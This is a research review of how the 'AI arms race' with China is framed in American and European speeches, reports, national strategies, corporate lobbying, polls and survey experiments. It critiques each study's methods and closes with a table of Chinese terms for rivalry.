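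Research on the reaction to DeepSeek has mostly measured tone or attention rather than the use of historical analogies. Chinese news articles were more positive about the company than Western ones, although most in both groups were neutral, and an article's tone does not show which analogy its writer used. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* tracked how discussion spread through communities on Bluesky, using a model adapted from epidemiology. It identified relevant posts by searching for "deepseek" or "deep seek", so it measured attention to the company regardless of any comparison a post made.

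Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI* addresses the analogy more directly, but it is a commentary by a researcher who has studied news about cloning and other new technologies. It warns that metaphors can mislead readers and that the first framing of an event can shape policy while the facts are still uncertain. For example, after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, fears of human cloning soon led many jurisdictions to ban it, despite a lack of evidence that it was possible. It is still unclear whether the Sputnik label had a comparable effect on AI policy.

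The phrase "Sputnik moment" is distinctive enough to search for easily, but a useful count would also include which country each writer said had fallen behind and what response the writer wanted.

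## Speeches, reports and national strategies

A count of news articles combines the words of journalists, companies and politicians. With a speech or an official report, researchers know who is speaking and can often tell what the speaker wants, so it is easier to distinguish promoting a race from describing one. There are also far fewer speeches and reports than news articles, so many scholars read them closely instead of counting phrases.

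### Threats and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts. Each had to be an official document or a public statement issued through an established channel, and come from someone with authority or recognised expertise. They included government reports, statements by scientists and think tanks, and articles from CNN and The New York Times. From government websites, they took only documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. The sample can therefore show how American institutions talk about AI in relation to security, but not how often they do so.

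Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and used three categories from research on climate policy to interpret the results. In *threat-based securitisation*, a speaker describes a direct danger to survival, often from a named enemy, and uses it to justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. In *risk-based securitisation*, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions. In *normal politics*, the speaker treats AI as one more issue on which governments make trade-offs. They associate arms race talk with the threat category, since a race implies an enemy and a reason to hurry.

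They mainly contrast President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. They cite the report as the commission's 2019 interim report. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of the labels in Biden's order and 3.3% in the commission's report, while "militarization" made up 1.6% and 10.7%. They conclude that the White House wrote about risks to manage and the commission about threats to defeat, and that each body's mandate helps explain the difference.

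That is plausible, but the codes partly measure a document's subject. "Militarization" accounted for 43.7% of the labels in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators. The report was about AI and national security, so it could hardly have avoided discussing military uses, whatever its tone.

Similarly, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the commission's 696 references to China as the most notable sign that it was constructing a hostile "other". But they applied the "adversary" code only 255 times across all 25 texts. Unless each label covered several mentions, most of the references did not present China as an adversary.

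The totals for the whole corpus are even less informative because the texts differ in length. One text, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, is a single sentence. A few long reports probably supplied most of the labels. The study also gives no figure for agreement between coders.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the administration in office may also matter, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones were more common under Biden. As they acknowledge, this is inconclusive. Their main comparison is between a security commission in the Trump years and the White House in the Biden years, so either the institution or the administration could explain the difference. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, also reads more like risk management.

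Most of the scientists and technical organisations in the sample wanted to protect humanity as a whole, not one country. Scholars call this *macrosecuritisation*. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, called for an international governance regime to deal with catastrophic risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was an exception and cast the United States as the defender of a "free world" under threat from China. Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda, was another exception and demanded an end to American help for the Chinese Communist Party's "authoritarian approach to artificial intelligence".

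The two authors conclude that governments should treat AI as a risk to manage, and over time move it into normal politics, because threat language encourages racing and makes international agreements harder to reach. But they do not think national security language always has those effects. If Washington made AI companies guard their models more closely to stop China from copying them, the models would also be harder for criminals to steal. They also point out that states first gave up biological weapons for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a treaty.

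These conclusions rest on theory and historical cases, since 25 texts cannot show what this language led governments to do. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Claire Boine goes further and calls such stories "central drivers" of AI law. Establishing that would require evidence that legislators who accepted a different story wrote different laws.

### Is the arms race talk about race?

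McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that American talk of an AI arms race with China is racialised, meaning that it draws on old ideas about Chinese people as a race. In McInerney's account, American speakers present the contest as a "clash of civilisations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1993 phrase for conflicts rooted in culture. They also revive the "Yellow Peril", a long-standing Western fear of being overrun by people from East Asia, and attach it to technology.

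McInerney collected material in 2022 and 2023 with Google alerts for eight phrases. One was "AI arms race", and the other seven combined "China" and "US" with a topic such as "AI competition". McInerney skimmed the headlines and closely read the relevant articles. This is a reasonable way to find examples of a pattern, but it cannot show how common the pattern is, and McInerney reports no counts.

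Some of the examples fit the first claim very well. In 2019 the journalist Craig Smith, who also worked with the National Security Commission, traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius. He wrote that Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties with "a docility that surprises Western observers". In 2023 Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force defended the ethics of American military AI by saying that "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass". He added that not everybody does, though his quoted words do not name China. Both men attributed a difference in AI policy to cultural inheritance, which is consistent with Huntington's theory.

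McInerney's other examples are weaker. McInerney objects to biological metaphors because they recall the idea of races struggling for survival, and cites Paul Scharre's comparison of automated warfare to the way competing animals evolve. Scharre was describing how each side adapts in response to the other, and the quoted passage doesn't assign a biological character to Chinese people. McInerney also quotes Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council, who wrote that Sputnik had awakened America's "animal spirits", a stock phrase in economics for confidence and drive.

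The commission's final report, published in 2021, is the most important official text in the debate. The commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition", which in their view was sharpening its wider rivalry with China, and that the Chinese government's progress, plans and resources "should concern all Americans". They also described the contest as one of values.

The two quoted sentences certainly present AI as a race, with a named rival and a duty to win, and the second treats China's progress as alarming however China uses it. But neither sentence mentions ancestry, religion or culture. The plans and resources they mention belong to a state, and a contest of values can simply mean democracy against one-party rule. McInerney accepts that the commission's criticism of Chinese authoritarianism is legitimate. A contest of values becomes a clash of civilisations when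 the speaker says that a people inherits its values, as Smith did. The quoted passages support McInerney's claim that the official language is polarising, but they don't show that it is racialised.

McInerney could reply that this test is too narrow. The article treats race as a structure that shapes what sounds sensible, so a text can rely on it even if the author uses no racial vocabulary and isn't prejudiced. That is possible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because sentences about the Chinese state and about Chinese culture would both count as support.

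The comparison with Japan is more persuasive. In the 1980s many Americans responded to Japanese cars and electronics with similar alarm, although Japan was a democracy and a military ally, so hostility to communism cannot explain every such reaction to an Asian competitor. In 1982 two car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death and blamed him for the loss of American jobs. Economic rivalry might account for the alarm about Japan, but it can't explain why the killers blamed a Chinese American.

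McInerney also describes the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018 to counter economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the people it charged were of Chinese heritage. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed to deny Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and technology. In both cases, officials or politicians treated Chinese people as likely agents of the Chinese state. Talk of an AI race may not have been the cause, since officials had other reasons to worry about espionage. Senator Tom Cotton defended the visa bill by comparing Chinese students to Soviet scientists in the Cold War, a comparison based more on geopolitics than on ethnicity.

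A researcher could help test McInerney's argument by comparing American texts about Chinese and Russian AI, recording how often each writer attributes the rival's conduct to its government and how often to its culture. If writers mentioned Confucius far more often than anything similar about Russia, McInerney's case would be much stronger.

### "Journey-Race" in committee rooms

Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* (2024) examines more than 300,000 words of talk about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of it comes from committee hearings, where legislators, officials, companies, academics and campaigners discuss AI together. Stone used social media comments on the proceedings to represent the public.

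Stone sorted the metaphors into "narrative frames", whose origins he explains in *Narrative Frames* (2026). He grouped 685 metaphors from an existing database by theme, checked the groups against 82 earlier studies of political metaphor, and ended up with 49 frames. The "Journey" frame covers any talk of moving towards a goal. "Journey-Race" is a version in which rivals hurry towards a prize under agreed rules. Stone treats "arms race" as a blend of the race frame and a separate "War" frame, in which the rivals are enemies rather than competitors.

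According to Stone, technology companies used the Journey-Race metaphor the most, and it was especially common in the United States and Britain. Civil servants preferred the vaguer Journey, as in "we're on the path". Political leaders tended to talk of building, journeys or war, while campaigners and academics often chose war but mixed it with many other metaphors. He argues that Journey-Race suits companies because it implies that the race has already started and that the prize is worth having. In his view, people then discuss rules as a way to keep the race fair without asking whether to run it, and the public is treated as spectators cheering for their champion.

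Journey-Race is much broader than race framing. Stone's examples include "we're on the fast track to AI compliance", which involves no rival, and "overcome obstacles to innovation", which need not involve one. His main example is Senate committee testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said there should be tests at regular checkpoints "as companies race to be the first". Amodei was talking about companies and asking for safeguards. A high rate of Journey-Race among companies would therefore not show that they often talked about beating China.

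Stone does not report how often each group used each frame, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were. Diffusion's *Narrative Frames*, a page from the consultancy through which Stone offers communications advice, reports a test of the method on political texts from the same three places. Coders labelled 862 fragments in 248,293 words and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, about the same as Nakamura and colleagues' political scientists achieved with their improved codebook. But that figure is for the 22 main frames. Journey-Race is a subdivision of one of them, and coders probably find it harder to tell apart from plain Journey than to recognise a journey at all.

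Stone's sample is also small for the comparisons he makes. Even if the 862 fragments were spread evenly across seven groups of speakers in three places, there would be only about 40 for each group in each place. He infers from the companies' consistency that they choose their metaphors deliberately. That may be true, but a handful of executives answering similar questions from similar committees would sound consistent anyway.

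Stone's boldest claim is that campaigners accidentally push the public towards the companies' view. He argues that because campaigners talk of war without naming a believable enemy, listeners look for one, settle on a foreign state such as China, and then want their own companies to win. This might be right, but Stone does not show that listeners go through these steps. American politicians and officials had been naming China as the rival for years, so people hardly needed to work it out from campaigners' metaphors.

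### Members of Congress on Twitter

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) counted three frames in messages about AI from members of Congress, tweets from the public with the hashtag "#AI", and New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. The frames were innovation (AI as a source of economic growth), ethics (its social risks) and competition (its geopolitical side, above all the danger of losing to China). A text could contain more than one frame. The shares below are calculated from his totals.

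| | Texts about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congress tweets | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The last figure, 69%, is far higher than CSET's estimate that about 3% of the same newspaper's AI articles in 2012–2020 used competition framing. The gap comes almost entirely from the word lists. CSET counted an article only if a term such as "arms race" appeared within 20 characters of "AI". Schiff counted a text if it contained any one of several dozen terms anywhere, including "China", "Russia", "ahead", "advantage", "war" and "navy". Few long newspaper articles would avoid all of those. He checked samples of how each term was used, in the newspaper articles as well as in tweets, and kept only terms that fitted the frame at least 75% of the time. But he measured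 the precision and recall of the full lists only on tweets, and the 69% is very weak evidence of how common race framing was in the newspaper.

The lists are more reliable on tweets, which are short and so less likely to contain a stray word. On 1,000 tweets from Congress that Schiff labelled himself, the competition list had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.79. Correcting for both raises the share from 13% to about 16%. But his definition of competition is broader than race framing. A tweet welcoming an Army research project on AI could count because it mentions the military, even if its author had no rival in mind.

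The share of Congress's AI tweets that framed AI as a competition rose from almost zero in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019. This is the clearest measured increase in such language among American politicians, and it happened while the share CSET measured in the press was falling or flat. It fits CSET's finding that the Senate was among the institutions most often linked to motivational uses of the frame. But Schiff found only 187 competition tweets in three years, or slightly more than one a week, so a few members could have produced much of the rise.

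Ethics rose even faster, from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI tweets, and overtook innovation. Talk of AI's harms grew alongside race talk in those years, so race talk evidently did not drive it out.

Schiff also used time-series models to test whether Congress's attention to AI followed that of other groups. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI, members of Congress posted about 22% more AI tweets than their average. For tweets about competition, the effect was 4% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and New York Times coverage also had no statistically detectable effect. Schiff suggests that politicians may take their cues on geopolitics from military and foreign policy experts. With so few tweets, though, the models could easily have missed a real influence. They also did not include companies as a separate group, so they cannot show whether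 lobbying had an effect.

### One race and several policies

By 2025 the White House was using the language that Schiff had seen spreading in Congress. Its AI Action Plan opens by declaring that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The phrase "this race" assumes that a race exists, so a reader who doubts that has to object to the premise before discussing the policy. The plan then describes what the winner gets: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", along with economic and military benefits. The word "will" rules out the possibility that several countries set standards together, or that the largest producer fails to set them.

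The sentence makes room for allies, unlike the usual picture of two runners. But it defines the lead by size, which favours policies that help American companies grow. This conclusion appears in the plan itself, which states that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

Others accept the same premise but want different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, from April 2026, describes Republicans who invoked the race to ask for faster permits, more coal power and fewer environmental rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked it to attack the administration for letting some AI chips go to China, and to promote a bill restricting exports of the most advanced ones. Supporters of chip sales can also invoke the race, arguing that it is better to keep China dependent on American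 technology. A count of the phrase "AI race" would group all these speakers together, so a researcher who wants to know what they want would also have to record the policy each one supports.

### National strategies outside the United States

Governments elsewhere also write about AI as a competition. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied how 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020, appeal to emotion. They found that the writers repeatedly set hope beside fear. The Belgian strategy, for example, says that the technology "can set us free" and, soon afterwards, that "we are at risk of falling behind".

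The Finnish document says that "Europe is very clearly lagging behind" the United States and China, and calls for Finland to become "one of the frontrunners among countries that apply artificial intelligence". Iceland's strategy describes the country as "in the vanguard" of technological infrastructure, alongside its Nordic neighbours.

These passages use the vocabulary of racing, but the contest differs from the one in the American plan. Several countries can be frontrunners at once, and Finland loses nothing if Iceland keeps up. Finland also aimed to lead in applying AI, which doesn't require building the most powerful systems. The passages are competitive, but most don't amount to race framing because no country has to lose. In the European texts, the United States is also one of the leaders Europe has to catch, whereas the American texts mention Europe, if at all, as an ally.

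Bucher and colleagues interviewed three policy experts, and one of the researchers sat on three committees that were writing strategies. One adviser recalled that one country's president had imposed a rhetoric of fear about missing the fourth industrial revolution, while another country wanted to be its region's innovation hub. In those two cases, at least, the language reflected a political choice as well as the drafters' view of the technology.

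However, the documents were not written independently. In 2018 the European Commission told member states to have a strategy by mid-2019, and governments facing that deadline probably read one another's drafts and the same Commission papers. If several strategies warn of falling behind, they may be repeating a single copied idea. Bucher and colleagues also did not count how many of the 22 strategies contain such warnings, and all of the documents predate ChatGPT.

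Zhumadilov is working on a much wider comparison, which covers every available national AI strategy from 86 countries between 2017 and 2026, in the original languages. A language model extracts what each document presents as the problem, its cause, the moral judgement and the remedy, and people check the results. Each strategy then receives a score for how much it emphasises each frame. Scores suit long documents better than yes-or-no labels because the European strategies ran from 12 to 136 pages, and a single sentence about a global race means less in the longest than in the shortest.

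The results are preliminary. Most strategies combine several frames, and the most common emphasis is building capacity, such as skills and infrastructure. Concerns about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology appear mainly in the strategies of lower-income countries and middle powers. Zhumadilov has not yet reported a separate score for race framing, so the study does not show what share of the 86 countries use it.

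Nobody else seems to have measured that share. The European Parliament's 2021 note says that people "regularly" describe AI development as a race, but it gives no count. Bucher and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach that found appeals to international competition in strategies including those of France and Germany. Stone noticed Journey-Race in Britain as well as in the United States. Competitive language about AI is widespread outside America. The examples these scholars quote less often describe a race that one country must win, but the scholars did not choose them to measure how common that idea is.

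Many governments seem to worry more about depending on other countries' AI than about losing a race. A minister who says that the country must not rely on American or Chinese AI may have no hope of overtaking either country, and may only want to be able to choose between them. CSET's coders might well have marked the minister's sentence as competition, since it is about rivalry between states.

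## Companies, lobbying and evidence of influence

Three accounts, all by critics of the race narrative, argue that American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to resist regulation and attract public money. The documents leave little doubt that companies used the idea this way, but it is much harder to establish whether doing so changed any policy.

### Three critical accounts

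In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a timeline of the US-China "AI arms race" with an introductory chapter, and it updated the timeline in 2025. The chapter argues that race talk grew from a "sporadic talking point" into an "increasingly institutionalized position". Its best example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission closed in October 2021, and that month its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, launched a privately funded successor with much the same leaders and aims.

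Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri closely reads statements by officials and companies but does not count them, and argues that deregulation would not deliver the promised security. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards would probably not last.

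*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the AI race narrative from 2017 to 2025. Liu presented much of its argument in an article for Transformer before the paper came out. The article cites advertisements, testimony and white papers, but doesn't explain how the four researchers chose them.

AI Now's opposition to the narrative doesn't make its quotations wrong. But someone looking for companies that invoked China will find them, and may leave out companies that asked for the same things without mentioning China, or that mentioned it and didn't get what they asked for. AI Now does report some evidence against its own thesis. Critics also try to influence policy, and AI Now's chapter is among the documents of a House hearing in April 2025.

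Liu discloses a different conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and the think tank RAND. Liu's article names both among the groups that seem to have shaped President Biden's China policy, and cites a WIRED report that traced the chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. CSET therefore took part in the policy debate as well as producing the main counts of competition framing in it.

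### What the companies said

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if new rules held American companies back on technologies like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which included "break up strengthens Chinese companies" as an answer to the question of whether to break up Facebook.

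Those notes are unusually good evidence of purpose because they connect the China argument to a specific threat to the company. They also show that Zuckerberg prepared the answer before any senator asked, though they do not show that he disbelieved it.

In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued that four antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. One of its complaints was that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials later made a similar case in a letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A researcher who classified texts by speaker would probably have counted the letter as coming from defence rather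 than industry.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

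The most informative documents are the submissions that companies sent in March 2025, when the White House sought public comment on its AI Action Plan. Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that every policy proposal in it invoked the country. OpenAI used the rivalry with China to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

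The other companies that Abiri quotes used the frame less heavily. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon, in the sentence Abiri quotes, mentioned national security but no rival.

Anthropic fits Abiri's thesis less well. It named China and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which is a form of oversight. Abiri also interprets Dario Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress against a pause as encouragement to accelerate, although a person can oppose a pause and still want regulation. In the testimony that Stone analysed, for instance, Amodei asked for safety tests at regular checkpoints.

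The submissions are weak evidence that companies gave officials the idea of a race. President Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in January 2025, two months before the companies wrote. Google's submission welcomed that goal in the same words, as a competent lobbyist would have done whatever the company believed.

Abiri quotes four of the more than 10,000 submissions the White House received. A systematic analysis would record who wrote each one, whether it used race framing and what it asked for, then compare the requests with the finished plan. If requests that mentioned China succeeded more often than the same requests without it, the framing may have helped. The researcher would still have to account for companies' existing access, since those that talk most about China may also be the ones officials already listen to.

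### From argument to policy

The case that companies influenced policy rests on three claims: a company used the race argument, it stood to gain, and policy then changed in its favor. The accounts document the first two well. The table shows what happened next in six cases.

| Measure | Race argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up Facebook | A break-up would strengthen Chinese companies (2018) | The government sued to break it up in 2020 and lost in court in 2025 |
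| Four House antitrust bills | They would help foreign rivals (2021) | None became law |
| Federal privacy bill | It could hold America back in a "global race with China" (2022) | Did not become law |
| California's SB 1047 | It would "let China take the lead on AI" (2024) | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Without it, America would lose the arms race (2025) | The House passed it and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
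| AI Action Plan | Beating China requires less regulation and more data centres (2025) | The plan adopted much of this but left out copyright |

The companies avoided the restriction they opposed in each of the first four cases, but most bills fail with or without arguments about China. Some Californians also opposed the privacy bill because they did not want Congress to override their state's stronger law. For SB 1047, the website had asked people to contact their assembly members, but the assembly still passed the bill. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. The China argument may have influenced him privately, but so may the companies' other arguments.

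Supporters of the ban on state laws invoked China, but lost by a nearly unanimous vote. The ban is the clearest counterexample to what Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Even where policy moved in the companies' favour, the timing does not always fit the claim that their lobbying caused it. Liu describes how Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning large Pentagon contracts, including a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. But the article quotes testimony that Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, gave to a House subcommittee in July 2023. This cannot have helped to win the 2022 contract, though Wang may have made the same argument in private earlier. The Pentagon's request for AI funding also rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8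 billion in 2024, but AI improved a great deal and war broke out in Ukraine during those years, which could also help explain the increase.

Lawfare, a website on national security law, writes that the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI "in large part" because of the argument that regulation would stop American companies from out-innovating China. That is plausible, but Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Those objections could have led to the repeal even without the argument about China.

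Political donations make the effect of the China argument harder to isolate. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave the same amount personally. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". If a politician who receives its support later votes against regulation, the vote could reflect the China argument, the money or the politician's existing views.

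To show that the argument itself mattered, a researcher would need evidence such as:

- an official's notes or emails explaining a change of mind
- successive drafts of a rule, with a company's wording appearing in the later ones
- a comparison of similar requests to the same officials, some with the race argument and some without it

Abiri compares the draft and final versions of China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The final version dropped blanket licensing and an unrealistic requirement that output be accurate, but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. Abiri links the changes to Chinese leaders' framing of AI as a race, though a government that wanted economic growth could have made them too. Abiri acknowledges that scholars must infer Beijing's motives from public statements and revisions because the deliberations are secret.

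### Believers and opposite demands

Many people who talk about a race presumably believe in it, and Liu accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Financial interest does not show whether they are sincere, because people often invest in what they believe. Shortly after publishing his 2024 essay on the contest with China, Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Liu presents the race narrative as a lucrative investment thesis for him, but Aschenbrenner may also have invested because he believed his own forecast.

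Companies may not have started the "AI Cold War" narrative. The literature review in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes it largely to state actors and pundits. Officials have also used the narrative on companies. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, called on technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned them about China's ambitions. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reported that by March 2026, when executives and lawmakers met at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington, both groups were talking about China in much the same way. This similarity would have made it difficult to tell which group was persuading the other.

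Companies that agree about the race can want opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need the chips, while Nvidia loses sales if those developers cannot buy its chips. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy journal, describes a wider split, in which American technology businesses look abroad for sales and the old consensus that security comes before exports is breaking down.

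The Biden and Trump administrations both used race talk, so it cannot explain why Washington tightened chip controls in 2022 and allowed more sales in 2025. The people in charge are a more likely explanation. Several of Biden's advisers came from the research groups that favoured controls. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks is a technology investor who says that winning means getting the world to run on American technology. Influence may depend more on who gets government jobs than on race talk.

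Opponents of large companies have also used the race argument. Biden's 2021 order on competition said that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness. AI Now argues that even these critics of concentration ended up with a policy that suited the big firms, because the proposals that followed would still have relied on computing power rented from the same few companies.

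The race narrative may narrow the choice of policies. Both sides of the chip dispute assume that America must stay ahead of China, which leaves little room for a proposal that the two countries slow down together. Liu reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to argue their case. One person's remark cannot establish an effect on Chinese policy, but it is direct testimony about a harm that most of the American evidence would not show.

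### What voters say

Race talk could influence policy by persuading voters, who then put pressure on politicians. How far voters seem to accept it depends heavily on the survey question.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. RAND interpreted the 72% who gave at least a 6 as agreeing that AI is a contest America must win. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans called US leadership extremely or very important. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. About 45% of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or a 10, close to Pew's 43%, so much of the gap between the headline figures may come from the threshold each organisation chose.

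Neither question includes a trade-off. When pollsters add one, the answers look much less favourable to the companies. In April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Even with that trade-off, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. A poll that TIME reported in 2024 also found most voters sceptical of racing ahead to compete with China without regulation.

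These polls, too, can have sponsors with a stake in the results. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reported similar results from a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers who want stronger protection from AI.

The polls suggest that voters can want America to lead and still want rules. They do not show how AI race rhetoric affects opinion, because respondents usually all hear the same question. Measuring that effect requires giving randomly chosen groups different wording and comparing their answers.

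### Experiments

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment of this kind in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, published. They registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to hunt through the data for a striking result. As described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everybody first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one short news article:

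- America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both.

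Of the three articles, only the one with Musk's warning had a detectable effect. It reduced support for military investment but did not detectably increase support for cooperation. The article about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect on support for either policy.

The size of the effect is unclear. The chapter reports a 27% decrease, while the GovAI summary says that information about the risks "slightly decreases" support. The 27% figure is most likely a difference of 0.27 points on the agreement scale, which would be a modest change. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of that size would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

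Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested whether further arguments change the minds of people who have just heard about a race, not the effect of the race framing itself. Participants had also read in the introduction that both countries were spending billions, which could explain why the article about staying ahead had no effect. Testing the framing would require a group that read about the same investments without the words "arms race". The survey also predates ChatGPT, and Americans who now use AI every day might respond differently.

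A newer experiment, Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, deals more directly with rivalry. In this pilot study, presented at a 2025 conference, they asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and varied how advanced it was and which country owned it. Support for advanced technology averaged 3.5 when it was American, 2.9 when it came from a friendly country and 2.6 when it came from a competitor.

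Only the preference for American technology is reasonably clear. Zhang and Zu's averages show a preference for technology from friendly countries over technology from competitors, but their main regression shows the opposite, so one of the two may contain a labelling mistake. Their planned full study, with 2,200 people each in the United States and China, should settle that question. But the design varies who owns the technology, so it can measure distrust of a rival's products but not whether talk of a race creates that distrust.

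## Chinese state media and specialist writing

American speakers often assume that China is racing them, while Chinese state media often blame the rivalry on Washington. To judge either view, researchers need to know what Chinese writers tell each other as well as what they tell foreigners. Most newspaper comparisons are little help because they rely on Chinese outlets that publish in English, such as the South China Morning Post. Researchers who use Chinese-language sources have a different problem, because the Chinese words for rivalry do not match the English ones.

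### Competition, contest and arms race in Chinese

竞争 (*jìngzhēng*) means competition of any kind, whether between shops or states. 竞赛 (*jìngsài*) means a contest, often with rules and a prize. It is the usual word for a race between countries, but it can also mean a school mathematics contest and need not suggest speed. Adding the word for armaments gives 军备竞赛 (*jūnbèi jìngsài*), "arms race". Writers also have several other words for rivalry.

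| Term | Usual meaning | Difficulty for a count |
|---|---|---|
| 竞争 | competition | Also forms part of 竞争力, "competitiveness" |
| 竞赛 | contest or race | Also covers student competitions |
| 军备竞赛 | arms race | Turns up in any search for 竞赛 |
| 竞逐 (*jìngzhú*) | to vie for something | Translators may choose "compete" or "race" |
| 博弈 (*bóyì*) | a strategic game between rivals | Also the word in "game theory" |
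| 赶超 (*gǎnchāo*) | to catch up and overtake | "Catch up" translates only half of it |

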